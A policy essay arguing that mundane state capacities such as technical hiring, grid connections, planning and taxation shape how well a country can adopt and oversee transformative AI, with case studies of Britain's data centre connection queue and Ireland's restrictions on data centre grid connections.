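# Which Ordinary State Capacities Determine Whether a Country Can Absorb Transformative AI

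## What it means for a country to absorb transformative AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change an economy and a society about as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly within years. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, sets a similar threshold of a transition at least as large as the one to farming or to industry. Because the definition concerns effects, an AI system could outperform every human expert and still not be transformative if hospitals, factories and tax offices went on working as before. Whether AI is transformative therefore depends partly on what a country manages to do with it.

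State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it has decided to do. Most of it is unglamorous work, such as granting planning permission, connecting a large factory to the electricity grid, hiring an engineer, collecting a tax, or paying a benefit into someone's bank account. *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, an essay by Watney, head of public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, breaks state capacity down into legal authority, flexible funding, technical talent and "implementation muscle".

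To absorb transformative AI, a country has to gain access to it and use it, oversee its risks, and support the people it harms. A country can do some of these things without the others. A small country could buy AI services for every school and clinic from an American company without employing anyone who can test them. Another could pay generous benefits to translators and call-centre workers who had lost their jobs to AI, while its own firms hardly used the technology.

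In 2025 and 2026, several writers on AI policy argued that a country's handling of very powerful AI will depend less on its AI laws than on these ordinary abilities. McBride (2025), in *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition*, criticised the usual list of what a country needs (computing power, energy, talent, capital) for leaving out the bureaucracy. The argument combines two claims. The first is that more capacity means more AI, built and used sooner, and the second is that more capacity means better oversight. Evidence for the first claim doesn't support the second. A country that halves the time it takes to build a data centre gets more computing power, but this doesn't teach its regulators anything about the models running there.

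The economists Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson shaped much of how economics now treats state capacity, most fully in *Pillars of Prosperity* (2011). They divide it into fiscal capacity, the power to raise taxes, and legal capacity, the power to enforce contracts and protect property, and they model both as investments. A government pays today for inspectors and courts that a later government will use. It therefore invests more when citizens share a common need, such as defence, and less when it expects to lose office to a rival who would use that capacity against it. Likewise, the capacity a country has for absorbing AI depends on earlier decisions, and its government may have sound selfish reasons for not adding to it.

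Political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that technologies with many uses, such as electricity or computing, shift the balance of power between countries as they spread slowly through whole economies. The country that invents a technology may gain less than one that trains enough ordinary engineers to apply it. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but Ding argues that the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories. His theory is about growth and power. It gives good reason to expect that a country's institutions affect how much it uses AI, but no particular reason to expect that they make that use safe.

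### From capacity to outcome

The argument is that ordinary state capacities determine what a government can see, decide and pay for, which in turn determines how well it governs AI.

Hiring affects what a government can see. *AI Preparedness*, a set of policy proposals from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, gives an example from the Netherlands. The Dutch government asked its Scientific Council for Government Policy to study AI and public values. The council spent three and a half years on a 500-page report that never mentions large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, which by CFG's account was released three weeks after the report. CFG concludes that a government without its own technical staff cannot ask outside advisers the right questions or judge between them when they disagree. This is plausible, but it rests on one anecdote. A ministry can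 also hire technical staff and ignore them, as CFG acknowledges when it says that experts need decision-making authority to be useful.

A country's electricity grid affects what its government can decide because it affects the government's bargaining power with AI companies. Companies that run frontier models, meaning the most capable models at a given time, are short of computing power. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes that other countries offer them sites and electricity in return for a contract guaranteeing the same models that American customers get. Leicht's *Cut Off* describes two ways this would protect access. A company that broke its promise could lose the power supply to a building it had already paid for, and if Washington tried to restrict exports of AI services, the companies that had invested abroad would lobby against it. Whether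 companies accept the offer depends on how quickly the country can supply the power. In an interview recorded in June 2026 with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, Leicht put the benchmark for a big data centre at 18 to 24 months and thought that offering a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts, roughly the output of one large power station) within one to two years would make a strong pitch. A country whose grid operator quotes six years has little to offer. Leicht also called the idea "somewhat hypothetical" and knew of no existing deal that contained such a guarantee.

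The ability to raise tax is the capacity with the simplest link to absorbing AI, because a government without money cannot support people for long or pay staff to test AI models. CFG argues that even an efficient government with expert staff could do little to steer the transition if it were severely short of money. CFG therefore wants countries to adapt their tax systems before wages start to shrink.

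In each example, the capacity helps only if someone uses it. The engineers need a minister who listens to them. The site with power gives the country leverage only if its negotiators ask for something in exchange. They would most likely ask for access, which does nothing for oversight unless the contract also covers testing.

### Four versions of the claim

The main statements of the argument differ in whose capacity they mean and what it is for.

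*The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob 2025), published by the research group Forethought, is about the United States federal government's own use of AI. Vaintrob worries that companies will work ever faster with the help of AI while the officials who supervise them do not. Even if the government's delay in adopting AI stays constant, the gap widens as progress speeds up. Suppose the power of the best tools doubles every year and the government runs one year behind. When companies work with tools of power 8, officials have tools of power 4. A year later the figures are 16 and 8, so the gap has grown from 4 to 8. As evidence of the delay, Vaintrob noted that private job advertisements were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI, and that the Department of Defense accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of federal AI contracts. Vaintrob attributes the delay to causes familiar from earlier technologies: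 scarce technical staff, convoluted procurement, old computer systems, heavy legal requirements, and officials who gain little from trying something new.

Vaintrob supports government adoption of AI but warns that haste could leave agencies dependent on the companies they oversee, or put unreliable systems into military decisions. But a government that puts adoption off is more likely to rush it in a crisis, with less testing. One proposed safeguard is to prepare teams of experts and alternatives outside government. A reader of *The AI Adoption Gap* on the forum LessWrong replied that any outside solution would itself need approval, procurement and staff training during the crisis, and might arrive no sooner than one built in-house. This is a good objection to the safeguard, and if it is right, it strengthens the case for building capacity early. Another reader, on the Effective Altruism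 Forum, found the paper too brief on the downsides of adoption, including dependence on AI inside government.

Part of Vaintrob's picture is already out of date. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (April 2026) drew on agencies' AI inventories, job data and interviews with federal technologists. It found that adoption had sped up, though a handful of large agencies still accounted for most of it.

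CFG considers a much wider range of policies. It drew up five possible futures for AI, started with more than forty policies and kept the twenty that held up in all five futures. In the fastest future, "Takeoff", AI systems automate their own research and improvement compounds. CFG writes that Europe could not then build the necessary capabilities in time, so they "must already be in place". This claim introduces a chapter on competitiveness, which proposes common European capital markets, faster permits for data centres, and hiring AI experts into government at near-industry pay. Only the hiring bears directly on whether a government can judge a dangerous model, since the other two would mostly change how much AI Europe builds.

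CFG also holds that the twenty policies work as a system and that carrying out only some of them does not bring part of the benefit. That is hard to reconcile with its list of the six most urgent policies. If every policy depended on all the others, nobody could show that any single capacity mattered, and a country short of money would have no way to choose which policies to fund.

Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, address the "middle powers", countries with working institutions and industry but no frontier developer of their own. They argue that these countries cannot win the race to build the best models but can still win the race to adapt other people's models to their governments and economies. This advice applies Ding's theory. Leicht and Ball leave four questions to answer: how to guarantee access to imported AI, how to reshape the public sector so that AI can change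 it, which bottleneck in the world's AI economy a country might occupy, and how to support citizens when income moves from wages to capital and from the home economy to the countries where companies build AI. These questions cover access, use and cushioning, but not testing models or the power to stop one.

Winter and Bullock take the narrowest view of capacity, focusing on oversight. They want governments to hold off on heavy regulation for now while acquiring the means to regulate well: reports from developers, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, secure ways to share information, and above all skilled people. They argue that recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and drafting lawful powers take years, so a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will act too late. The burden on industry can be tiny. One reporting rule, which the Biden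 administration proposed and later officials abandoned, would have had about five companies each email the government every few months.

Winter and Bullock think the stakes are so high that governments should spend almost without limit on such preparation, even on measures with a 95 per cent chance of wasting the money. This reasoning would justify almost any measure with a small chance of doing good, so it answers objections about cost but doesn't help governments choose between measures. They still have to choose, because engineers with experience of frontier models are scarcer than money.

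Winter and Bullock address the fear that a government with more power to regulate will use it too soon or for bad ends. They answer that most of their measures give government information and staff rather than powers to forbid, that elected bodies must supervise the agencies, and that they left wider emergency powers off their list for this reason. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025), whose Justin Bullock is not the co-author of *Radical Optionality*, describes two dangers. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across most mental work, could give states so much power to watch and control people that they become despotic. It could also strengthen private groups until the state loses its legitimacy. On that account, more state capacity helps only up to a point, and only as long as society can hold the state in check.

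### Chips, models and political will

A rival school holds that access to AI matters more than ordinary state capacity. Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026), in their *Foreign Affairs* article *The AI Divide*, point out that the United States and China hold 90 per cent of the world's computing power and employ 70 per cent of its top machine-learning researchers. France, India and Britain have "substantial state capacity" but remain exposed, because every query to a frontier model runs on infrastructure that foreign companies control and foreign governments can restrict. Countries cannot stockpile AI as they do oil, because a model installed in a national data centre soon falls behind without its maker's updates. In the article's best example, Washington reportedly suspended a technology deal with Britain in December 2025 in a quarrel over food safety standards, which no improvement to the British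 grid would have prevented.

By May 2026 Leicht had more evidence. The American company Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software, and had given it only to selected firms, most of them American. OpenAI then limited the release of a similar model. In *Cut Off*, Leicht expects such rationing to become normal because of security fears, shortages of computing power, and a United States government inclined to use access as leverage in other disputes. A plan for middle powers in Forethought's newsletter likewise describes secure access to frontier AI as their biggest lever.

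Leicht has co-written one of the main cases for adapting AI well and has also made the main case that access comes first. The two positions are more compatible than they seem, because nobody can adapt a model they cannot get, and one of the few things a middle power can offer in exchange for access is a powered data centre, delivered on time. Self-reliance costs far more. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht guessed that a group of middle powers would need about $500 billion over four years to build a frontier model together. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) takes a middle position, advising middle powers to secure enough capacity of their own without trying to match the two leaders in every layer of the technology.

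Other writers blame a lack of political will. Watney estimates that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in 2026), the federal office that tests frontier models, would need about $84 million a year to do everything President Trump's own AI plan asks of it. The United States can afford this, and Watney attributes the missing money to inertia, crowded priorities and a lack of political interest. Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* similarly traces the mistakes of middle powers to governments that do not grasp how fast AI is moving.

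Outsiders have trouble telling whether a government lacks will or capacity, because an office neglected for years ends up with no staff and then looks incapable. The clearest evidence of weak capacity comes from governments that decided to do something, budgeted for it and still could not carry it out. A government that never tried provides little evidence of what it could have done.

### Finding the binding constraint

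Settling such disputes case by case requires answering three questions. Was the capacity the binding constraint, meaning the one limit that, if eased alone, would have changed the result? Could money or imports have replaced it? Did it change how well the country oversaw AI, or only how much AI it built and used?

An invented data centre shows how the first question works. Planning permission takes 1 year and a grid connection takes 6. The developer applies for both on the same day, and building, which takes 2 years, starts when both have come through. The slower of the two applications sets the start, so the total is

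max(1, 6) + 2 = 8 years.

If the government halves planning time, losing some political support, the project still takes max(0.5, 6) + 2 = 8 years. Halving the wait for the grid instead cuts the total to max(1, 3) + 2 = 5 years. If the grid wait fell to 1 year, the project would take 3 years, and any further cut to that wait would save nothing until planning sped up too. Once governments ease the binding constraint enough, another takes its place, so a finding about one country in one year may not hold for its neighbour, or for the same country later.

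That result depends largely on two assumptions. The first is that the developer can apply to the grid before getting planning permission. If permission had to come first, the steps would take 1 + 6 + 2 = 9 years, and faster planning would save half a year. The second is that the project gets permission. If planners refuse four in every ten applications, faster decisions would still save no time on the original timetable, but persuading planners to refuse only one in ten would raise the number of finished data centres from six to nine.

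Money can sometimes replace a weak state capacity. Suppose the developer pays for gas turbines on the site, and they are running after 2 years. The total becomes max(1, 2) + 2 = 4 years, with no change at the grid operator. Some capacities are harder to replace. A government can hire consultants to assess a model, but the Dutch episode suggests that it needs someone on its own staff who can tell good advice from bad.

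These figures don't cover oversight. Suppose a government office has enough staff to test 12 models a year, but developers give it only 4. Doubling the staff would not increase the number of models tested. If a law or an agreement opened 20 models to testing, the office would test 12, and staff would become the limit. Proponents of access are right in the first situation, and proponents of capacity are right in the second.

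Even a real change in oversight can be hard to detect, and a short public record of AI failures is weak evidence that anyone is monitoring the systems. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026), a statistical comparison of countries, found that those with more digitised administrations were less likely to have any AI incident on public record. It attributes this to smooth administrations handling problems internally before outsiders notice. Such governments might also have fewer accidents, although among countries with at least one recorded incident, the more digitised ones did not have systematically lower rates.

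## Britain: planning permission and the queue for grid connections

Britain comes close to a clean test of state capacity, because its government settled on a goal and then struggled to carry it out. In the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025, ministers promised to create AI Growth Zones, areas with easier planning and better access to power, and they have since changed planning and electricity rules several times. *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing by Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026), puts the country's data centre capacity at about 2 GW and the government's estimate of its 2030 need at about 6 GW. The gap is therefore at least 4 GW, and it may be wider because the 6 GW in HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) refers to AI data centres, while the existing 2 GW includes buildings that run bank websites and company email.

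### From planning application to working data centre

A developer in England usually starts by asking the local council for planning permission. Under the national planning framework, which applies only in England, councils must now give substantial weight to the country's need for data centres. According to Tucker's *Data Centres & AI Growth Zones in planning*, an article from the law firm Burges Salmon, ministers were also proposing at the end of 2025 to spend £4.5 million on a national team of planning experts to advise councils, and to make it easier for ministers to "call in" an application and decide it themselves.

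Before January 2026, developers had to apply to the council to build a data centre, however large the project (Norton Rose Fulbright, *Data centres now nationally significant infrastructure projects*, 2026). They can now ask the Secretary of State to treat a data centre as a nationally significant infrastructure project, a category that also covers large power stations. If the minister agrees, the minister decides the application instead of the council. Forsters' *Data centres formally brought into the NSIP regime* explains that the regulations set no minimum size, so the minister judges what counts as nationally significant. The national route takes 18 months on average, and the government wants to cut that to 12. It also allows a single consent for a data centre and the power plant that feeds it, which Browne Jacobson's *Data centres and on site energy generation* presents as a way to avoid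 the delays of applying twice.

Tucker expected few projects to bypass local planning. Alexander (2026) mapped the sector in *Inside the reality of Britain's data centre boom* and found that most new capacity would do so. Both can be right, because a few very large projects account for much of the planned capacity.

The developer also needs electricity, so it applies for a connection to the high-voltage transmission network or, for smaller sites, a regional distribution network. Engineers study which new lines and substations the site would need, and the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the grid and its connection queue, decides what to offer. A "Gate 2" offer is firm and has a connection date, while a "Gate 1" offer is only indicative and has no date. The developer then has to guarantee some of the network companies' costs in case it pulls out. The industry body techUK,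 in *Ofgem outlines next steps for demand connections reforms*, reported waits of up to eight years.

Construction takes about two years and costs about £9.5 million per MW, or £950 million for a 100 MW site. Both figures come from Ofgem's *Curate* (2026), the energy regulator's consultation on reforming the queue. Developers can apply for permission and a connection at the same time, and can build while they wait for the connection.

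### Why the queue is so long

Between November 2024 and June 2025, the demand queue, the list of projects with offers to draw power from the grid, grew from 41 GW to 125 GW, nearly three times Great Britain's peak electricity demand of 45 GW. Nearly all the growth was on the transmission network, where the queue grew from 17 GW to 97 GW. Ofgem attributes about 73 GW of the total to some 315 data centre projects, though its press statement gave "at least 80 GW" (Bambridge, *UK energy regulator demands guarantees to stem 'speculative' data centers*, 2026).

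The government wants to raise capacity from 2 GW to 6 GW, and the extra 4 GW is about 5 per cent of the 73 GW in the data centre queue. If all 6 GW had to be new, the share would be only 8 per cent. Forty projects in the queue are for 500 MW or more, and they average 785 MW each, so five or six of them would provide the extra 4 GW. Britain has enough proposed data centres, but it has trouble telling which ones will be built and getting power to those first.

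Ofgem attributes the length of the queue to the value of a place in it. Land rises steeply in value once it has planning permission and a grid connection, while applying for the connection costs little more than the engineers' studies. A place in the queue allows its holder to build but does not oblige them to. Some firms collect sites, permissions and connections only to sell them on, and can profit from a single sale out of a large portfolio. Serious developers also apply in several locations in case one application is refused. Every extra application makes connections scarcer, which raises the value of holding one. In response, owners of at least 9 GW of projects that had requested battery connections switched their requests to data centres between May 2024 and August 2025.

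Nobody knows how much of the 73 GW is speculative. Ofgem infers that a "material volume" is, based on the incentives and the implausible total. Building everything in the queue would cost about £693 billion, or 23 per cent of Britain's yearly output. Other counts support this inference. The consultancy Barbour ABI found 173 projects with just over 14 GW in the construction pipeline in September 2026, according to ServerNews' *173 проекта на 14 ГВт* (2026). *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026), a trade newsletter piece based on official tables, reports that NESO expects 8.7 GW of data centres to be connected by 2036. The increase from today, 6.7 GW, is about 9 per cent of the queue.

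Network planners have to allow for phantom projects, so they reserve capacity that viable projects could have used and plan new lines in the wrong places. Building enough lines for every project in the queue would mean preparing the grid for more than twice its present peak demand, mostly to serve projects that will never be built.

### What reordering the generation queue achieved

Britain first reformed the queue for power stations and batteries waiting to feed electricity into the grid. Places used to go to whoever applied first, and by December 2025 more than 700 GW was waiting, about four times what the National Energy System Operator (NESO) thought the country would need by 2030. NESO replaced this system with a requirement that projects be ready to build and needed under the government's plan for clean electricity. In December 2025 it announced that 283 GW was in line for firm offers.

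Anthony at GridteamAI (2026), in *Grid queue cut to 283 gigawatts, dates slip*, breaks down NESO's data on the 554.8 GW left without a fixed date, which is somewhat more than the drop in the headline figure. Developers chose that status for 205.7 GW and never applied for a firm offer for another 127.3 GW. A further 217.3 GW was ready but exceeded what the plan needed of its technology, and only 4.5 GW failed the readiness test. So 60% of the capacity that lost its date did so because its owners did not ask for one. Their reasons are unknown, but the result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to shorten the data centre queue by asking people to commit.

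Shortening the queue has not yet made connections punctual. NESO had promised protected dates to 340 of the most advanced projects, but by February 2026 it was clear that 210 of them would have their date or connection point changed. A new connection point does not necessarily mean a delay, but NESO also had to reissue 51 per cent of the first protected offers. It had planned to send every firm offer by the end of September 2026, but the deadline for the last ones is now March 2027. The National Audit Office, which checks government spending, found that 50 of the 56 grid upgrades needed for the 2030 plan would finish after their optimal date, and that none of the government, Ofgem or NESO was yet tracking whether connections were getting faster. However, according to New Energy World, network operators brought forward 7.8 GW of generation projects by an average of six years under earlier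 reforms.

The reform did far less about data centres. Ofgem decided in 2025 to treat large users of power as needed by default, so they only had to show that they were ready. According to NESO's data, 98.5 GW of them are in line for a firm offer, more than twice the country's peak demand. This resulted from Ofgem's decision, and a better-staffed NESO would have let the same projects through under the same rules.

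### Charging for a place in the queue

Ofgem's July 2026 proposals apply only to data centres. Developers requesting more than 40 MW would have to put up a "commitment fee" of £237,500 to £712,500 per MW when they accept a connection offer, or £23.8 million to £71.3 million for a 100 MW site. They would get it back when the site starts drawing power and lose it if the project does not go ahead. Developers would also have to meet milestones by showing that they have a credible customer for the computing, orders for electrical equipment with long delivery times, and the money and skills to finish. Those who miss a milestone could lose their place in the queue.

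Ofgem compared three ways of returning or raising the fee and scored each out of five on four criteria. A lump sum returned at the end scored highest, with 16 points, against 14 for a fee that rises over time and 13 for one returned in stages. The difference in totals came from the scores for how simple each scheme would be to run, since all three designs totalled 11 on the other criteria. In an earlier consultation, more respondents had favoured each of the other two designs than the lump sum. The rising fee would have given developers repeated reasons to drop a project that no longer made sense.

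The fee would slightly reduce the returns on genuine projects, and the loss would be larger if the network connected them late. Ofgem modelled a 100 MW data centre earning a return of 14.7 per cent a year. With the highest fee, the return falls to 14.2 per cent if the site connects in 2029 and to 13.0 per cent if it connects in 2035, because the money is tied up until then.

A separate reform could undo part of the deterrent by shrinking the guarantees that developers already give for network costs. An industry panel unanimously backed it in July 2026, but Ofgem has yet to rule on it. In a sample of 19 data centres, Ofgem found that the reformed guarantees would start at an average of 0.2 per cent of project cost, compared with a median of 7.9 per cent under the present method. Ofgem treats the guarantees and the fee separately because guarantees protect bill-payers and the fee deters speculators,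 but a developer deciding whether to stay in the queue will add them together. If the sample is typical, even the highest fee would leave the total roughly unchanged (7.5 + 0.2 = 7.7 per cent), and the lowest would make a place on the transmission network cheaper to hold than it is now.

The queue had tripled by June 2025, and Ofgem planned to decide on its remedy late in 2026. Eighteen months is a reasonable time to write careful rules, but building a data centre takes only somewhat longer.

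### Growth Zones and the Covenant

While the regulator worked on the queue, ministers tried to let chosen projects bypass it. They have designated five AI Growth Zones, in Oxfordshire, the North East of England, North Wales, South Wales and Lanarkshire in Scotland, each meant to hold data centres of more than 500 MW. Sites there get cheaper electricity and help with grid connections. The *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress report from the science and technology department (DSIT), credits the zones with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs, but lists taking them "from designation to delivery" as work still to do. A delivery unit is supposed to line up power, planning permission and customers for each zone. Three of the five are in Wales and Scotland, where England's national planning framework does not apply.

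The Tony Blair Institute had warned in *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* (2025) that a zone could become a label for projects that would have happened anyway. It wanted a dedicated authority for the zones and planning decisions within eight months. It also argued that zones could not close the gap without wider reform of planning and energy.

The Data Centre Covenant, which the Treasury published with the Budget on 28 October 2026, extends special treatment beyond the zones. Its five tests cover electricity bills, local investment, the environment, jobs and national security. The environmental test, for example, limits new sites to 1.3 units of electricity for each unit that reaches the computers. The Covenant is voluntary, but a "strategic" data centre that passes gets help to connect to the grid faster, and an "exceptionally strategic" one may run its own generators, such as gas turbines,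 until it is connected. Alexander (2026), in *'Completely lacking in teeth'*, described what the government offers in return, a "ministerial control centre" that will reserve grid connections and speed up planning decisions.

Campaigners quoted there called the tests toothless. Law360's *UK Data Centre Covenant May Cloud Investment Decisions* reported lawyers' concern that developers can't plan around conditions nobody has spelled out. It is also hard to convince people of the local benefits. Clark and colleagues note that a £10 billion campus at Blyth in Northumberland, with up to ten data centres, should create 400 permanent jobs on site.

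### Planning, the grid or the price of electricity

Suppose a data centre has to open by the end of 2030 and its developer applies for planning permission and a grid connection in December 2026. If construction takes two years, the developer needs planning permission by the end of 2028. The national route takes 18 months, which leaves six months to spare. An eight-year wait for a grid connection would last until December 2034, and even a four-year wait would leave no slack. On these figures, the grid connection determines whether the data centre can open by 2030, and cutting the planning process to 12 months would not help. Planning refusals could still matter, though, as local opposition is growing.

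The best single piece of evidence that the grid is a barrier is Microsoft's withdrawal from a major AI data centre in Essex, which it had planned with the British company Nscale. Koopman (2026), in *Healey's grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls*, reported that Microsoft withdrew after delays in getting power threatened the timetable. Microsoft had announced $30 billion of British investment a year earlier, when the country's electricity prices were already well known. The industry body techUK, in *Ofgem details proposals to remove speculation from the demand connections queue* (2026), called the queue arguably the most significant barrier, though its members have an interest in shorter waits.

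Anthony at GridteamAI disagrees and considers the electricity bill the best explanation for how little Britain has built. In the second half of 2025, very large business users in Britain paid 21.76p per kilowatt-hour, against a median of 10.47p across the 14 European countries that reported and 6.23p in France. A 100 MW data centre running at full power all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours, which would cost about £191 million at the British price and £92 million at the median. The £99 million difference is more than the highest commitment fee for the same site, which Ofgem would refund. The largest Growth Zone discount, £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, would save the site £21 million a year, about a fifth of the difference.

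Companies that chose France because of these prices do not appear in the British queue, so the record understates the effect of price. There are still signs of weak demand. Koopman reported an analysis by the research group Science Works, which found that only 13 per cent of planned capacity was under construction and that more than two-fifths of planned capacity had no announced tenant. Will Stone, one of its contributors, took this to mean that demand for computing in Britain might be low. Alexander's mapping found much of the existing capacity unused. NESO's forecast of 5.4 terawatt-hours for 2026 is consistent with that, since it implies an average draw of about 0.6 GW from sites with 2 GW of connections, though operators always keep some headroom for busy hours and breakdowns.

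The lack of tenants is weaker evidence than it seems, because few customers will sign up for a building with no date for its electricity. For projects that already have a customer, the grid is probably what stops Britain reaching 6 GW by 2030. If NESO and Ofgem fix that, the next constraint will most likely be the price of power, which better handling of applications won't reduce. Letting favoured sites run gas turbines uses private money to ease the grid constraint, but leaves network connections as slow as before.

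### Whether a country needs its own data centres to oversee AI

If Britain had 6 GW of AI data centre capacity by 2030, it would host more AI, and the Treasury thinks it would also be safer. The Treasury argues in the Covenant that Britain must not rely "almost entirely on other countries" for AI data centres as AI enters the health service and defence, and that 6 GW would keep Britain involved in international discussions and secure its access to models. Domestic capacity would also give Britain options if computing power became scarce worldwide.

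The Tony Blair Institute makes the case in more detail, using a division from the AI Opportunities Action Plan: sovereign computing that the state controls, domestic computing that private firms run on British soil, and international computing that Britain uses abroad. Some data, such as data on patients or nuclear power, may be too sensitive to send to a machine under a foreign government's control. And if public services come to depend on AI, somebody has to keep them running in a crisis. The institute thinks Britain lacks the money, land and energy to compete in training frontier models. It wants enough capacity at home to use AI safely and leaves the rest to partners. That position is sensible, but it does not settle how much capacity is enough, and patient records and defence systems alone would need much less than 6 GW.

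These arguments apply to secure use, but the location of the servers makes little difference to most oversight. Testers can examine a company's closed model over a network, by sending it questions and tasks, if the company lets them. A law that obliges AI companies to report on their models can apply to any company selling in Britain, wherever it runs its machines. A country can also build oversight before it has many data centres. Britain built the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models and which the Covenant itself calls "world-leading", while it held about 3 per cent of the world's computing power.

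Hosting data centres gives Britain only limited control over them. Alexander found that American technology companies are taking over the sector, and these companies answer to the US government wherever they build. British inspectors can still enter the buildings, and courts can order the data centres to stop operating. The state can also cut off their electricity, as in Leicht's proposal to trade electricity for access to AI, but outside its favoured sites Britain connects new users too slowly to offer that trade.

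The oversight case for domestic computing is stronger where researchers need machines that no AI company controls. They may want to retrain a model to see whether its safeguards survive, or study one whose weights anyone can download, without asking a developer's permission or showing it the results. Britain's main public machine for such work is Isambard-AI, a supercomputer that the University of Bristol switched on in July 2025. It belongs to the AI Research Resource, which gives British researchers and start-ups free computing. DSIT says AI computing capacity grew tenfold in a year, from 2 to 21 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations a second), and the target is 420 by 2030. The government is also expanding the supercomputers at Cambridge sixfold and has set aside up to £250 million for cloud capacity, so even its public research programme does not rely on supercomputers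 alone.

None of this needs one of the very large grid connections in the queue. Isambard-AI runs on less than 10 MW, well under the 40 MW at which Ofgem's proposed fee begins. At the same efficiency, the whole 2030 target of 420 exaFLOPs would take less than 200 MW, about 3 per cent of the 6 GW. All of this does need money and a decision about who gets time on the machines, since medical researchers and start-ups want them too. A government that cared only about testing AI could rent most of its computing, own a few machines for confidential work, and ignore the grid queue.

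One argument does tie large domestic computing capacity to oversight. A regulator who finds a dangerous fault in a model will hesitate to suspend it if hospitals would immediately stop working. Spare capacity at home could make the threat to suspend believable, if there is another model to run on it. If the only good models come from two or three American companies, the spare capacity doesn't help, and a contract with a second supplier might do more at a lower price.

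Ministers could make data centres useful to overseers by attaching conditions to the grid connections they grant. Four of the Covenant's five tests cover bills, local investment, the environment and jobs, and don't address what the computers are doing. A condition on that, such as giving AISI early access to the models a tenant runs, would fit most naturally under the fifth test, on national security.

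## Ireland: limiting data centres to protect the electricity grid

Ireland connected so many data centres that it ran short of grid capacity, whereas Britain has many proposed but few working. Large American technology companies run their European operations from Dublin, and most of the country's data centres are around the city. According to the CSO, Ireland's statistics office, data centres used 5 per cent of the country's metered electricity in 2015, 22 per cent in 2024 and 23 per cent in 2025, when homes used 28 per cent. Consumption by all other customers rose by only 8 per cent over the decade, so data centres account for about three-quarters of the growth in electricity use.

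Data centres use a far smaller share of electricity in most other countries. *Re-balancing the digital bargain*, a briefing by the law firm Philip Lee, cites European Commission estimates that they used 18 per cent of electricity in Ireland in 2022, 5.2 per cent in the Netherlands and 3 per cent in Germany. It also reports that 97 per cent of Irish data centres are in Dublin, compared with 44 per cent of Dutch ones in Amsterdam. This concentration strained the lines and substations that carry power into the Dublin area, while growing demand strained the country's generating capacity. Solving one problem would not have solved the other, since a new power station in the west, for example, would not have relieved Dublin's lines.

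### The direction of November 2021

After the grid operator EirGrid warned it about both problems, the energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), told the network companies on 23 November 2021 to offer a data centre a connection only if this was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. A written answer to the Oireachtas (2024), the Irish parliament, lists the criteria: whether the site was in a "constrained" region, whether the developer would bring dispatchable generation or storage at least equal to its demand, and whether the data centre could cut its use of the grid on request, with or without generators of its own. Dispatchable means that the operator can turn the plant on when the grid needs it, which rules out wind and solar on their own.

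The government denied in its answer that the direction was a moratorium. Formally it was not, but EirGrid classed the Greater Dublin region, where developers wanted to build, as constrained. William Fry's *CRU Publishes Long Awaited Final Policy on Data Centre Connections*, another law firm's briefing, calls the result a de facto moratorium that went against government policy. RTÉ's *80% of data centre energy must come from renewables* reports the same view from Digital Infrastructure Ireland, which represents the industry.

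Data centres' electricity use nevertheless rose 91 per cent, from 4,012 GWh in 2021 to 7,663 GWh in 2025, most likely because companies with earlier contracts were still filling their buildings. Annual growth slowed from 31 per cent in 2022 to 10 per cent in 2025. The CRU cites an EirGrid forecast that data centres will use 31 per cent of the country's electricity by 2034 under contracts already signed. That forecast assumed 9.4 terawatt-hours (TWh) for 2025, but the CSO's metered figure was 7.7 TWh, so either EirGrid overestimated or the two bodies count differently.

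### The rules of December 2025

On 12 December 2025 the CRU replaced the direction with a policy that applies only to data centres. Its requirements depend on a site's maximum import capacity, the most power it may draw from the grid. The CRU measures this in megavolt-amperes (MVA), and for a data centre 1 MVA is close to 1 MW.

| Maximum import capacity | Generation or storage | Renewable electricity |
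|---|---|---|
| Under 1 MVA | None | None |
| 1 MVA to under 10 MVA | A generating unit on the site, behind its own meter, that covers the full import capacity | 80 per cent of yearly demand |
| 10 MVA or more | Dispatchable generation or storage, on site or nearby, that covers the full import capacity and has its own meter and grid connection | 80 per cent of yearly demand |

The thresholds apply to the whole data centre, and the CRU has ruled out splitting a project into small applications to stay under 1 MVA. Even the smallest sites can be refused a connection because of their location. Matheson's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026) says that applications from before 12 December 2025 stay under the old rules, and Philip Lee agrees. Only William Fry's briefing says the new policy also covers existing applications.

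A generator counts only at its "de-rated" capacity, which allows for the hours when it will be unavailable. If the rules credited a gas turbine with 90 per cent of its rated output and a battery with 40 per cent, a data centre with an import capacity of 100 MW would need about 111 MW of turbines (100 / 0.9) or 250 MW of batteries (100 / 0.4). For large sites, Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025) adds that "nearby" means electrically close, ideally at the same point on the network, and that several data centres may be able to share one generator. The plant must sell into the wholesale market, so it supports the whole system. The data centre can't start up, or grow to its full capacity, until the plant is working.

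Data centres of 1 MVA or more must also match at least 80 per cent of their yearly demand with additional renewable electricity from the Republic of Ireland. To count as additional, the electricity must come from a wind or solar farm that is new or completely re-equipped and has never received support from a state subsidy scheme. Developers can build such farms or sign long-term contracts to buy their output. They must present a credible plan when they apply for a connection, and must comply in full within six years after the data centre first draws power.

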